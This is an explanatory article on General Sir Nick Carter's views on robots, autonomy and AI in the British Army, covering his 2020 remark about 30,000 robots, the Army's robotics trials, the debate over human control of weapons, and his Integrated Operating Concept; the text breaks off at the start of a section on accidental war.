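# General Sir Nick Carter on robots, autonomy and AI in the British Army

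## Who is Nick Carter, and what did the Army do with robots under him?

General Sir Nick Carter (born 1959) is a retired British Army officer. He led the Army as Chief of the General Staff (CGS) from September 2014 to June 2018, and then all the UK armed forces as Chief of the Defence Staff (CDS) until November 2021. Most of his career had little to do with robots, but in November 2020 he said that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots.

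He joined the Royal Green Jackets, an infantry regiment, in 1978. He took command of its 2nd Battalion in 1998 and led it in Bosnia that year and in Kosovo in 1999, where his peacekeepers stood on a bridge between crowds of Serbs and Albanians. In 2004 he commanded an armoured brigade and the British forces in Basra, in southern Iraq. In 2009 and 2010 he ran NATO's southern command in Afghanistan, around Kandahar, with 60,000 to 70,000 troops. At his last hearing before MPs, printed as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Work of the Chief of Defence Staff* (2021), he recalled that when he arrived there he needed seven means of communication to talk to his seven task forces, and that it took another three or four months to get a common network. He gave this as one reason he felt strongly about shared data systems.

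Between that command and a second senior post in Afghanistan, he redesigned the Army. The 2010 defence review had cut the regular force by 12,000, according to King's College London's *Global Britain global army*, and there was still not enough money for what remained. The Chief of the General Staff put Carter in charge of a study team to work "from first principles" (British Army, 2013). Their plan, Army 2020, shifted the Army's focus away from long stabilisation campaigns like the one in Afghanistan. It centred on a high-readiness division of three armoured infantry brigades, whose infantry ride in armoured vehicles and fight alongside tanks, plus an air assault brigade.

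Carter became Chief of the General Staff two years after the study reported, and Chief of the Defence Staff on 11 June 2018. Since 2024 he has advised the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former prime minister's policy organisation, on peace and security.

### What a CGS and a CDS can decide

Both posts carry less power than their titles suggest. A CGS heads the Army and holds its budget, but according to the Ministry of Defence's *How Defence Works* (2020), the Army may move money between its tasks only if it stays within the spending totals set by the ministry's head office and the government's manpower commitments. Other budgets also fund some of what the Army fights with. Carter told MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *SDSR 2015 and the Army* (2016), a hearing on the Strategic Defence and Security Review of 2015, that much of his communications and surveillance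 equipment came under a separate joint command and that he depended on the Royal Air Force's budget for air defence.

The CDS is the government's senior military adviser and sits on the board that the defence secretary chairs. When Carter held the post, the CDS did not command the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The CDS gained that power through the reforms described in the UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025), more than three years after Carter left.

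Neither officer can order a military operation, which needs a minister's authority, and neither buys equipment. During Carter's time as CDS, a committee under the ministry's head of finance decided on major investments, and a separate organisation, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), bought the equipment.

Carter relied on this division of labour in November 2021, when the MP Mark Francois, a former defence minister, questioned him about procurement at the House of Commons Defence Committee. Government auditors had graded 36 major defence programmes, marking those on time and on cost as green. Carter guessed that perhaps half a dozen were green, but none was. He told the committee, "What I'm responsible for is the capability of the Armed Forces," and said several times that procurement was not his responsibility. Francois replied that soldiers have to fight with whatever the system buys,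 so the head of the armed forces must answer for it at least indirectly.

Carter was right about the formal rules. But capability includes equipment, and an officer who is responsible for capability while other people control the equipment can do little except argue, which is more or less how Carter described his job. He did criticise the ministry for specifying a requirement in great detail, putting it out to competition and picking the best value for money, which left suppliers with little reason to innovate. He doubted that this could work for fast-changing technology such as robots. So when Carter spoke of thousands of robots, he was describing a force he would argue for but had no power to approve.

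### The Russian threat and the strike brigades

As CGS, Carter described the threat at length in *Dynamic security threats and the British Army* (2018), a speech he gave on 22 January 2018 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He called Russia the most complex and capable state threat to Britain since the Cold War. He said it was competing through bribes, cyber attacks and propaganda as well as arms, and he thought it might start hostilities sooner than the West expected, probably in a way nobody had foreseen.

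Much of the speech was about hardware. Carter said Russia had increased its launch platforms for long-range missiles twelvefold in five years and could use them to create "missile domes", areas in which its own forces could move freely and NATO's could not. In Ukraine, he said, Russian forces had combined electronic warfare with large numbers of drones to find targets and direct accurate fire at them almost at once. He added that Russia was developing weapons that need fewer soldiers, "for example missiles, drones and two man tanks", because of its unfavourable population trends.

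In his RUSI speech, Carter said the British Army needed an improved Challenger tank and Warrior infantry vehicle, the new Ajax armoured vehicle, a new infantry carrier, better surveillance for long-range fire, protection from air and missile attack, and a new communications system. He proposed no robots or artificial intelligence for it, and the only drones he mentioned were Russian. For greater numbers he looked to people, saying that reservists and recently retired regulars could bring the force to nearly 140,000 after mobilisation. In 2016 he had told the House of Commons Defence Committee that he wanted to talk about "an end strength of 120,000", counting regulars and reservists together. He used that figure again in his 2020 remark about robots.

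Carter's main decision about the Army's structure in these years was the strike brigade, a medium-weight armoured force that could drive itself to a distant war. He reasoned that if Russian missiles could keep ships and aircraft away from a region such as the Baltic, a land force able to travel up to 2,000 km by road would give ministers another way to get troops there. On arrival, the brigade would spread out over a wide area and come together quickly to strike. This relied heavily on junior leaders, whom Carter regarded as one of the Army's strengths.

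Each brigade was to have two regiments of Ajax, a tracked vehicle, with 50 to 60 in each regiment, and probably two battalions of infantry in a different carrier. UK Armed Forces Commentary's *After the SDSR* (2015) noted that this carrier was to have eight wheels. By the end of Carter's time as CGS the Army had settled on the German Boxer, and Drummond's *UK Strike Brigade Update* (2018) paired it with Ajax as the core of the plan. Half the brigade was tracked, and it was light only compared with tanks, so the common description of strike as a switch to lighter, wheeled vehicles is fair only for the infantry. In 2016 Carter accepted that Ajax was heavy, after an MP put it at 40 tonnes, and he expected the infantry carrier to weigh around 35.

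According to RUSI's *Strike*, the idea for the plan came from France's fast-moving intervention in Mali in 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the government committed to buying Ajax before anyone had clearly settled what the vehicle was for. The 2015 review then announced the brigades before the Army had fully worked out the concept. Carter's own evidence fits this account. He said the Army first wanted Ajax to replace an old family of reconnaissance vehicles, and only later concluded that it could do more.

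He planned to learn by experiment, as the Army had with mechanised forces in the 1930s. One early lesson was that armoured vehicles need fewer supply trucks if they tow their own trailers, as German ones did in 1940. He expected a first usable capability in 2021 and, by about 2025, a brigade that could move at 30 days' notice. This strike brigade would join two armoured infantry brigades in a war-fighting division of 40,000, the structure that the House of Commons Defence Committee's *SDSR 2015 and the Army* (2017) describes. Army 2020 had planned for three armoured infantry brigades, so the strike brigade replaced one of them. Critics attacked the change, and it did not last beyond the 2021 defence review.

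### Remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy

Robots were a smaller matter in these years, though the Army had used them for decades. The word "robot" covers machines that differ mainly in how much a person still does.

A remotely controlled machine only carries out the commands of a person, who steers it throughout. The Army's Wheelbarrow, a tracked bomb disposal robot, has worked like this since 1972. A partly autonomous machine does some of the task itself, while people set the goal and stand ready to step in. For example, a truck might follow the vehicle in front without anyone touching the wheel. A fully autonomous machine completes its task without human direction after launch. Israel's Harpy, a small expendable aircraft, circles over an area, finds an enemy radar by its signal and dives into it.

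These labels fit individual functions better than whole machines. A vehicle might find its own way across a field while a soldier aims and fires its gun by remote control. The step from the second level to the third is big, particularly for a weapon, because it removes the person who would otherwise notice a mistake.

### The trials, before and after June 2018

The best-documented trial of Carter's time as CGS was a resupply trial in Michigan. The "last mile", the stretch between the most forward base and the troops in the field, is among the most dangerous parts of a supply route. The UK and the US had agreed in 2014 to work together on the technology. In November 2017 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, announced their first joint demonstration, a week-long experiment, in *US and UK Armies lead the way in world-first for robotic vehicles*.

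It had three main parts. A British six-tonne truck led two American trucks in a convoy at up to 25 mph, with software controlling speed and steering while safety drivers kept watch. British soldiers used an Xbox controller to remotely drive a Polaris, a small all-terrain 4x4 with cameras and laser sensors. The third part was the Hoverbike, a British prototype drone with four rotors that can carry more than 100 kg and is controlled from a tablet.

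Dstl concluded that the demonstration had shown an "initial capability" in uncrewed resupply, a modest but fair finding for a first outing with safety drivers. The announcement gave no figures for breakdowns, how often people had to intervene or time saved, so it shows that the pieces could work together but not how well they would do in mud or under fire.

The government ordered bomb disposal robots for the Army while Carter was CGS. In September 2017 it announced a contract worth up to £55 million for 56 T7 robots from the American company Harris, after a £4 million demonstration phase, as DE&S's *New £55m contract for Harris T7 bomb disposal robots* reported. That is just under £1 million per robot at most. Like the Wheelbarrow it replaces, the T7 is remotely controlled, but it is more dexterous and has a hand grip that lets the operator feel what the robot's arm is touching. Carter had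 left the post by the time the first four robots reached the Army, which happened in December 2018 according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2018).

Preparation for Autonomous Warrior, the Army's large robotics experiment of 2018, began while Carter was still CGS. The maker of the Sherpa, a compact remote-controlled reconnaissance vehicle, showed it to the Army in Oxfordshire on 10 May, apparently in 2018, and Smith Engineering describes the event as part of the Autonomous Warrior series. The public launch came at a conference on 20 June 2018, nine days after Carter became CDS. There the new CGS, General Mark Carleton-Smith, gave his first address in the post and called for "big bets" on technologies that might bring an exponential advantage. The Ministry of Defence's *British Army set to redefine warfare with joint Autonomous Warrior* (2018) also linked the experiment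 to Carter's main project, predicting that robotic systems would play a key role in strike.

The main exercise started on Salisbury Plain on 12 November 2018 and ran for four weeks. More than 200 people took part. Most of the troops came from a Royal Tank Regiment battlegroup, joined by American soldiers, Royal Marines and RAF personnel. They tested drones and ground vehicles for last-mile resupply, surveillance, long-range targeting and urban fighting. The Ministry of Defence's *Army start biggest military robot exercise in British history, Defence Secretary announces* put the number of products and systems at over 70, while DE&S counted more than 50 at the end. At least one vehicle, the large tracked Titan Strike, was armed with a machine gun. UK Defence Journal's *Robot wars autonomous warrior exercise wraps up* reported that a human operator had complete control of the gun.

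DE&S wrote that the exercise assessed the machines for surveillance, resupply, command and mobility. The scores do not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell which machines impressed the soldiers and which failed. The resupply work with the Americans continued after Carter left the Army post. The U.S. Army's *US UK coordinate autonomous last mile resupply* describes a later stage, in which a British uncrewed ground vehicle, the Viking, delivered supplies to an American one.

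## What did he say about 30,000 robots, and what did he mean?

Carter made the remark in an interview with Deborah Haynes, the foreign affairs editor of Sky News, on Remembrance Sunday, 8 November 2020, two years after the Autonomous Warrior exercise. He also warned her of the risk of another world war. He said the country would see an armed force "designed for the 2030s", though it would not get there overnight. Haynes evidently wanted details. TweakTown's *UK armed forces boss*, which has the longest quotation of his answer, gives his reply as "No, I can't spell that out, not least because decisions haven't been taken."

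He then said he was hinting at a different way of measuring effects, meaning what a force can achieve. His example was a total strength of 120,000 in which 30,000 "might be robots, who knows?" Carter asked people to be open to the idea that effect, and perhaps not numbers, should decide what the armed forces do.

Carter hedged the figure heavily but was much firmer about using robots. In the same interview, he said Britain would "absolutely avail ourselves of autonomous platforms and robotics wherever we can", a line quoted in Drone Wars' *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots writes to Defence Secretary* (2020).

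The example was awkward for his argument, though, because he was using a headcount to persuade people to stop judging an army by its headcount. Most of the coverage led with the number.

### How headlines turned it into a forecast

Most outlets kept the word "could" but weakened or dropped his other hedges. The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says* and Digital Trends' *Robots could soon make up a quarter of U.K. army* both ended the quotation just before "who knows", and Digital Trends also changed the date from the 2030s to "soon". Fox News (2020) raised the share to "at least a quarter", although further down it reported that he was speaking hypothetically. Paul's *British Armed Forces Could be Recruiting Robots by the 2030s* presented the guess as fact, stating that 30,000 of the 120,000 "will be" robots.

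Several outlets also wrote of "robot soldiers", which suggests machines replacing infantrymen one for one. Carter was quoted as saying "robots", and the Army's robots at the time were mostly trucks, drones and bomb disposal machines.

Some writers were more careful. Engadget's *UK general says a quarter of the army could be robots* noted that Carter was not setting firm targets. Three weeks after the interview, Payne (2020), of King's College London, used the 30,000 robots as a thought experiment about leadership in combat. He wrote that "no one knows for sure" what the robots would change, and he expected combat to stay distinctively human for a long time because robots were not yet good enough.

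Carter was vaguer about numbers later that day on the BBC's *Andrew Marr Show*. The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army* reported him saying that there would be robots on the battlefield in ten years, and that "there already are today". He thought this might change "the manpower mix". He also stressed the reserves, and said the Covid pandemic had shown their value. When asked whether the government's defence review would recommend a smaller army, he repeated that nobody had taken any decisions.

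### The March 2020 podcast

Carter had already used the figure in a podcast about eight months earlier, which a newspaper reported in March 2020 as a prediction that a quarter of the Army would be robots. He gives no fraction in the words The Defense Post quotes. He said that in ten years the Army would have 30,000 robots, 30,000 or 40,000 reservists, 40,000 of "what we might call regulars at the moment" and 20,000 civilians. The Defense Post described the civilians as technical specialists, mainly for countering cyber threats.

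The list adds up to 120,000 with the lower number of reservists and 130,000 with the higher one, so robots would make up 25% or 23% of the total. The newspaper therefore probably calculated the "quarter" itself. The calculation is fair, but it makes a rough list look like a planned ratio.

The table sets this sketch beside the real Army, as counted in the Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics 1 October 2020* (2020).

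| | Carter's sketch of the Army in ten years | The Army on 1 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 40,000 | 83,780, including 3,740 Gurkhas |
| Reservists | 30,000 to 40,000 | 29,790 volunteer reservists |
| Other service personnel | not mentioned | 4,240 |
| Civilians | 20,000 | not in this count |
| Robots | 30,000 | not in this count |
| Total | 120,000 to 130,000 | 117,810 |

### Was he counting reservists?

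An army of 120,000 that included 30,000 robots would have 90,000 people. The press compared Carter's total with the 73,870 trained full-time soldiers the Army was then reported to have. (The Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics 1 July 2020* (2020) gives the official figure for that date as 73,780.) On that comparison, he was proposing to add about 16,000 people as well as the robots. That would have exceeded even the Army's target of 82,050 full-time soldiers, which it was already failing to meet. It is very unlikely that he meant this.

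The numbers make much more sense if he was counting reservists. In 2016 he had used 120,000 for regulars and reservists together, and the whole Army numbered 117,810 in October 2020. Reducing it to 90,000 people would then mean a cut of nearly 28,000, or almost a quarter, with robots making up the difference.

The podcast supports the same conclusion. Its three groups of people add up to exactly 90,000 if the lower figure for reservists is used. But 20,000 of those are civilians, whom the official count of service personnel excludes, so only 70,000 would be regulars or reservists. It isn't clear whether Carter was still including the civilians in November. If he was, the most drastic change in his sketch was the cut to 40,000 regulars, about half of what the Army had, although the November headlines were about the robots.

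His phrase "what we might call regulars at the moment" leaves some room for interpretation. Carter expected the line between full-time and part-time service to blur. In March 2021 he said that the reserves should include experts whom the forces could not afford to employ full-time. Some of the reservists and civilians in his future force might therefore do work that regulars did in 2020.

He never defined a robot either, and the figure means little without a definition. The T7 bomb disposal robots cost up to about £1 million each, so 30,000 at that price would cost nearly £30 billion. Thirty thousand drones small enough for a soldier to carry would cost a tiny fraction of that. A swarm of twenty drones could count as twenty robots or as one system. Carter also said in the podcast that future machines would often be "dispensable". An army that expects to lose its drones would have to count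 them more like ammunition than soldiers, by how many it can replace as well as how many it owns.

### The budget and the recruitment shortfall

Carter had a practical reason to talk about the 2030s that weekend, because the Ministry of Defence had been hoping for a multi-year budget to go with the government's review of defence and foreign policy. The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, had just dropped the long-term spending review because of the pandemic and planned to set budgets for only one year. Carter told Sky News that he would keep arguing for long-term money. Gizmodo's *UK Defense Chief Says Army Could Have 30,000 Robots by the 2030s* quoted him as saying that modernisation meant "you are going to park some capabilities, perhaps from the industrial age", and look towards those of an information age.

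That kind of change is hard to make on a one-year budget, because the forces give up equipment they already have for equipment that may be years away, and they need some confidence that the money will still be there. Carter was negotiating with the Treasury when he gave the interview, so it can reasonably be read as partly a pitch, and a round number of robots is easier to picture than "modernisation". He got his settlement later that month, and by March 2021 he was calling it generous and saying it let the forces plan to 2030.

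General Mark Carleton-Smith, Carter's successor as head of the Army, had made the same case about a week earlier, telling reporters that he wanted an army of "boots and bots". Army Technology reported that he envisaged armoured vehicles as "motherships", or command hubs for robots, while swarms of drones found targets for long-range artillery. He wanted teams of people and machines to be commonplace by 2025. This was closer to a plan than anything Carter said on Sky News, since it had a date and gave the machines particular jobs. The British Army's *Army of the Future* describes a supporting project to equip one light brigade with robotic systems by 2025.

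Some reports linked the robots to the Army's trouble finding recruits, which Digital Trends described as one reason for the move towards them. In July 2020 the Army was 10.1% below its requirement for trained full-time soldiers. That gap of about 8,300 people was too small to explain 30,000 robots, and by October it had narrowed to about 6,700. In the quoted parts of his interviews, Carter argued that the number of posts mattered less than people thought, and he did not offer robots as a way to fill empty ones. He made the same argument in March 2021, when the government was about to cut the Army to 72,500. According to ITV News' *Army to be cut by nearly 10,000 troops* (2021), he said that what mattered was the forces' lethality and relevance.

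Whatever its military merits, this argument is convenient for a government that wants a smaller army. A ministry can cut soldiers quickly, but the robots meant to replace them may arrive late or never.

### Who may fire a weapon

Carter's remark alarmed people who campaign against autonomous weapons. British policy in 2020 was that a person had to control any use of force. The Ministry of Defence's drone doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, had ruled out developing systems that "operate without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". For example, the i9, a prototype drone at the time with six rotors and two shotguns, could fly inside buildings and use AI to identify targets, but a soldier operating it remotely had to decide whether to fire.

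On 20 November 2020 the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) wrote to the defence secretary, Ben Wallace. The signatories included staff of Amnesty International, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Drone Wars. They said Carter's comments appeared to conflict with the policy and asked whether it had changed. The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied on 4 January that it had not. The ministry wrote that British weapons would always be under human control and that none would be able to attack a target without it.

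The ministry was right on this narrow point. Carter had talked about robots and autonomous platforms, and a truck that drives itself to the front line with food and ammunition breaks no rule about weapons. But he had not said whether any of the 30,000 would choose whom to kill, so it was fair to ask.

The campaigners' broader objection was harder to answer. They worried that the government's idea of human control relied too much on the design and testing of a weapon and too little on the moment of its use. They wanted people to control where a weapon operates, for how long, and what it may attack. They also rejected the government's view that existing law was "more than sufficient" and asked for evidence to support its suggestion that automating parts of targeting would protect civilians.

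The ministry's assurance doesn't settle this, because "human control" can mean different things. It can mean that a soldier approves each shot from an i9, or that an officer launching a radar-hunting Harpy chooses the time, the area and the type of target, although nobody approves the particular attack.

The difference matters more when there are many robots. If each of 30,000 robots needed its own operator, the operators would take up a third of Carter's 90,000 people, and the robots would save far less manpower than their number suggests. To save much more, the Army would need each person to oversee several robots, so the robots would have to do more on their own. They could drive and search by themselves while people made every decision to fire. In a fast battle, though, waiting for those decisions could easily slow armed robots down, and commanders would then have a reason to relax human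 control over firing.

The government later reworded its policy, saying in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy that it was unacceptable for systems to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* welcomed the recognition that a limit was needed, but complained of a lack of detail.

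### Two Typhoons, ten Mosquitoes and a hundred Alvina

Carter explained the reasoning behind his numbers better in March 2021, using aircraft instead of soldiers as his example, in a speech to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London. He said in *Chief of Defence Staff IISS speech* that by 2030 an RAF formation of eight Typhoon fighters might become two Typhoons, 10 Mosquitoes and 100 Alvina. (The official transcript has "Alvino".) Mosquito was a planned jet drone that would fly alongside crewed fighters, and Alvina was a project for swarms of small drones. He called this "another way of generating significant mass" and said the same would happen on land and at sea.

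Mass is the amount of fighting power a force can use. The old formation has eight aircraft and the new one has 112, only two of which carry a pilot. If an enemy shoots down four of the eight Typhoons, the old formation loses half its strength and perhaps four pilots, whereas the new one can lose four small drones and still have 108 aircraft and all its pilots. The defender also has to find and track many more objects, and may use up expensive missiles on cheap targets. Some drones can search while others jam radars or act as decoys. This depends on the drones being cheap enough to lose, which is why Carter wanted machines that were "more dispensable, cheaper and less exquisite".

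The Army made the same case for its own robots in *Army of the Future*, which described fewer soldiers on a given piece of ground and more platforms that were "smaller, cheaper, and plentiful". This would add mass and put fewer lives at risk.

The number of aircraft overstates the new formation's strength, however. A small drone can't carry a Typhoon's weapons or fly as far or as fast, so 112 aircraft are not fourteen times as powerful as eight. For some jobs, such as a long-range strike with heavy bombs, the six missing Typhoons could matter more than the 110 extra drones. The drones also have to share information and take orders over a network that an enemy will try to jam. Carter said the machines needed ever more sophisticated networks, with no single point of failure. He also said that older equipment would stay useful for some time, perhaps in smaller quantities, and that the forces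 would have to experiment because nobody could yet predict the right mix.

When he spoke of effect on Sky News, he seems to have meant that a commander should ask what the whole formation can do and how much of it will survive, and should treat the number of pilots or soldiers as one factor. The aircraft example is easier to check than the 30,000 robots. It is also more useful, because it specifies the machines and what they would replace.

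The RAF ended Mosquito in June 2022, at the design stage. The Alvina trials flew swarms of small drones, but without Mosquito, Carter's formation had no middle layer. The RAF kept the general idea and in June 2024 published a strategy for drones that work with crewed aircraft. Drone Wars' *An Overview of British Drone and Drone Development Programmes* describes this as "one or more" drones flying with or near a piloted aircraft and taking on tasks such as surveillance and electronic warfare, whereas Carter's example had 55 for each Typhoon.

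## How did robots and AI fit his view of war and deterrence?

Robots were one part of Carter's larger argument about how Britain should use its armed forces. He set out that argument in the Integrated Operating Concept, a short doctrine paper published by the Ministry of Defence on 30 September 2020, less than six weeks before the Sky News interview. He had announced the project almost two years earlier in his first RUSI lecture as CDS, published by techUK as *Chief of Defence Staff 2018 RUSI Lecture* (2018). He told peers in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022) that he had written the paper himself. The ministry has since withdrawn the *Integrated Operating Concept* (2020) as "no longer current".

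### Rivals who avoid open war

Carter launched the paper at Policy Exchange, a London think tank, with a speech that the government published as *Chief of the Defence Staff, General Sir Nick Carter launches the Integrated Operating Concept*. He began by arguing that Russia, China and other authoritarian states draw no line between peace and war, and believe they are already in a mostly political conflict with the West. They use cyber attacks, disinformation, mercenaries and legal pressure, and keep each act too limited to provoke a military response. He even said that none of them could afford a war in the usual sense.

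He thought they had learned this from watching Western campaigns for thirty years. They saw that Western forces preferred to strike from a distance, and that casualties, cost and delay wore down public support. So they bought long-range missiles, air defences and drones to counter Western military strengths. Against Western societies, they used methods that free countries find hard to block without giving up some of their own freedom.

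The Ministry of Defence's *Introducing the Integrated Operating Concept* uses Crimea as its main example. Russia seized the peninsula in 2014 without triggering a war-fighting response, and other countries then had to choose between accepting the result and starting a war to reverse it.

That is a fair account of Crimea, but it doesn't fit the rest of the fighting in Ukraine well. The drone-directed bombardments that Carter had described in 2018 were ordinary war to the people being bombarded. Russia stayed below a threshold only in the sense that NATO countries chose not to fight. That threshold can move because it depends partly on what the defenders will tolerate.

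### "Operating" all the time

Carter concluded that forces that wait at home for a war will miss most of the contest. His paper therefore separates "operating", which is constant, from "war fighting", which is a last resort.

Operating has three parts. Protecting covers Britain itself, including its networks, its infrastructure and the nuclear-armed submarine that is always on patrol. Engaging means stationing people abroad, training partner forces and keeping up contacts, including with adversaries. Constraining, the most aggressive part, can mean going into combat alongside a partner's troops, acting covertly, or sailing warships through waters that another state claims.

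This reversed the usual way of organising an army. Britain had built its forces for major war and adapted them for everything else. The Ministry of Defence now proposed to build forces for operating and adapt them for war at varying notice. It would still design some forces, including the reserves, mainly to fight.

The reversal is probably the riskiest step in the argument. A battalion that spends its year training African soldiers gets little practice at fighting as part of an armoured division, and it might not have long to prepare if Russia moved as early as Carter feared. But he insisted at the launch that operating would deter nobody unless Britain could also fight a war. In 2022 he told the International Relations and Defence Committee that soldiers could work in Africa, the Middle East or the Baltic as long as the Army could bring them back to fight as a division.

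The services already planned campaigns together, which the forces call "jointery". Carter's next step was integration, in which small units would routinely draw on all five "domains" (land, sea, air, space and cyber) and the forces would work more closely with allies and the rest of government. He warned that the whole would be only as strong as its weakest domain.

Modernisation came last. Carter wanted to retire "sunset" equipment, which would become too vulnerable or redundant, to make room for "sunrise" equipment. He admitted at the launch that the hard part was to "find a path through the night" between the two.

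Robots belong to this last step, but they played little part in the launch. Carter mentioned neither robots nor artificial intelligence in his speech, and the only drones he mentioned belonged to Britain's rivals. The paper, however, predicts that a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems will make forces much more lethal, and that swarms of "self-coordinating smart munitions" will threaten expensive crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. Autonomous systems were therefore both a threat to the old equipment and part of what would replace it.

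### The fifth C

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. British doctrine divided it into four Cs. A state must understand its opponent (comprehension), have forces that could stop or hurt it (capability), convince it that those forces would fight (credibility) and tell it what an attack would bring (communication).

Carter added a fifth, competition, in *Chief of the Defence Staff, General Sir Nick Carter's annual RUSI speech*, given in December 2019, nine months before the paper came out. He said the political warfare Britain faced required "a more dynamic approach". He also wanted more investment in comprehension, including better intelligence and more people working abroad. He quoted the scholar Antonio Giustozzi on the modern folly of trying to change the world without first studying it.

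The case for the fifth C is based on the danger of a fait accompli, a quick seizure of territory that leaves it to the defender to start a war. A threat to retaliate works poorly against this, because the attacker doubts that anyone will begin a major war over a small piece of territory already lost. Carter's answer was to have troops there first. In *Global strategic context and a return to great power competition* (2021), a talk to a veterans' charity that repeats long passages of his December 2020 RUSI lecture, he asked whether Crimea would have gone differently if British troops had been exercising with the Ukrainians the week before.

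Nobody can know whether the troops would have deterred Russia. They would have done so only if Moscow believed that attacking them would bring Britain into the war. If Moscow had doubted that and attacked, Britain would have faced a worse choice than it did.

Robots would do little for this part of his theory. Drones can help with comprehension by watching a border, but they do less for presence. Carter said in January 2018 that NATO's eastern members thought a platoon of infantry was worth a squadron of F-16 fighters as a sign of commitment. An enemy that killed thirty British soldiers would probably start a war with Britain, but the loss of thirty robots might only cost Britain some money. In Carter's scheme, then, people would do most of the competing, and robots would matter more if competing failed to prevent a war.

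### Smaller, faster and less armoured

The 2019 lecture also has Carter's fullest description of the future force. He read out ten traits, which the Integrated Operating Concept repeated almost unchanged. The force would have smaller, faster equipment that was harder to detect. It would give up some armour for mobility, and rely more on stealth, electronic warfare and deception. It would mix crewed, uncrewed and autonomous machines on a common network, with software it could update quickly. It would also fire at targets beyond its line of sight.

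Carter said the forces should look for the functions where the "ethical application" of AI and autonomy could bring an advantage, making machines "smaller, lighter and, perhaps, greener". A vehicle with no crew can be smaller and lighter because it needs no seats or armour to protect them.

He still wanted to keep heavy equipment, though. In the same lecture he called it "excellent news" that the Army would soon start to receive the heavy Boxer infantry carrier. In the RUSI lecture of December 2020, after winning his budget settlement, he put more weight on conventional strength. Forces News' *Military Chief Warns Of Russian Aggression Not Seen 'Since The Cold War'* quotes him as saying that deterring Russia takes warships and aircraft as well as cyber weapons. He added that it was "too early to plot the demise of the tank".

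### Hiding and finding

The ten traits follow from Carter's prediction that war would become a competition between hiding and finding. If sensors can detect almost everything, and weapons can hit almost anything the sensors detect, a force survives by staying hidden.

His example in the IISS speech of March 2021 was the war over Nagorno-Karabakh the previous autumn, in which Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian tanks. RUSI's *The Key to Armenia's Tank Losses* explains why tanks are so hard to conceal. Thermal cameras are now common and work by day and night. A crew can screen its vehicle to block the heat, but the men give it away when they step outside to urinate. On exercises, Western tracked vehicles struggle to hide even from their own side's drones, because their track marks lead to the wood where they are parked.

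Once a drone has found the tank in the wood, a commander has to decide to attack, and a weapon has to receive the location before the tank moves. Carter wanted to connect every "sensor", "decider" and "effector" through a shared network, the digital backbone. In this example, the drone is the sensor, the commander is the decider, and the effector could be an Army gun, an RAF aircraft or a Navy missile, whichever is best placed. Without a shared network, the drone's operator may have to pass the location through several headquarters, and by then the tank may have gone.

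The ministry predicted in its paper that AI would sift data from so many sensors that armed forces would find it extremely hard to hide anywhere on Earth.

If that is right, it is a problem for another part of Carter's plan. Giving up armour for speed makes sense when a smaller, faster vehicle can avoid detection. If the enemy finds it anyway, the crew is worse off than in a tank. RUSI called it a serious error to conclude from Nagorno-Karabakh that tanks would soon be obsolete. Uncrewed machines avoid part of this problem because an army can accept losing them, which is a better argument for robots than any Carter based on headcounts.

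He also drew the lesson that mass could be a weakness when concentrated, because a large force gathered in one place for too long is an easy target. The swarms of drones he recommended in the same speech could generate mass without this weakness if they were spread over a wide area. Dispersed units have to act without waiting for orders, so Carter wanted to keep the British habit of telling junior commanders what to achieve and letting them decide how.

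### "3, gusting 4"

The forces were a long way from having such a network. In November 2021 the MP Richard Drax asked Carter to rate, out of ten, how well they were meeting the digital challenge. Carter told the House of Commons Defence Committee, "Perhaps 3, gusting 4".

His immediate explanation was that the technology kept changing. He had already given the committee a more specific reason, that the forces kept their data in "stovepipes", separate stores that made it hard to share. He blamed people as much as technology, saying that the forces needed to value data engineers as highly as an infantry company values its marksmen. The ministry had appointed a chief data officer the year before, whose main tasks included setting common standards.

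Carter compared the network he wanted to an iPhone, which connects to the cloud without its owner thinking about it and stays useful for years because its apps update themselves. The forces had tested the idea that year on the voyage of the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth, whose escorts could spread out over up to 1,500 nautical miles. Carter said they were making progress but finding it hard.

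A score of three or four is low for a force whose future depended on its network, though it is a rough personal judgement and not based on a published scale. Carter thought Britain was probably ahead of the United States in many ways, because the larger American services were even more separate from one another. The score still matters for his 30,000 robots, which would depend on the same network.

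### What he said about AI

Carter said little about AI on its own and usually mentioned it as one of several technologies. In the 2018 lecture he expected the decisive effect to come from combining processing power, connectivity, AI, robotics, autonomy and quantum computing. He gave much the same list in 2019, without robotics. He expected the forces to find the right combination through experiments, some of which would fail.

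In 2018 he supported this by paraphrasing Barry Watts and Williamson Murray, who wrote about military innovation between the world wars. Tanks, radios and radar changed war only once armed forces had worked out the tactics and organisation to go with them. Carter's paper was an attempt to do some of this work in advance.

Carter made his clearest statement about the purpose of AI in March 2021, when he told the IISS that modern forces depended on data. He said the internet would collect the data, the cloud would store it, and "artificial intelligence will apply it". He expected almost every level of the forces to have data scientists, whom he compared to the interpreters British troops had relied on in Afghanistan. In this account AI is a tool for using information, and he did not describe it as a commander or a replacement for one.

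He said even less about ethics. He used the phrase "ethical application" without explaining what would be unethical. In the 2021 charity talk he said that the West had to win a competition with authoritarian states to define the right legal and ethical framework for autonomous weapons, but he did not say what that framework should contain. He also wanted the law to leave soldiers enough freedom to seize opportunities in battle. He did not discuss how that freedom would fit with strict human control over weapons.

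### From a ladder to a spider's web

Carter worried about accidental war throughout these years. In January 2018 he called miscalculation the greatest risk in dealing with Russia. He pointed to the false missile alert in Hawaii earlier that month and the shooting down of the airliner MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. He also called the parallels with 1914 "stark".

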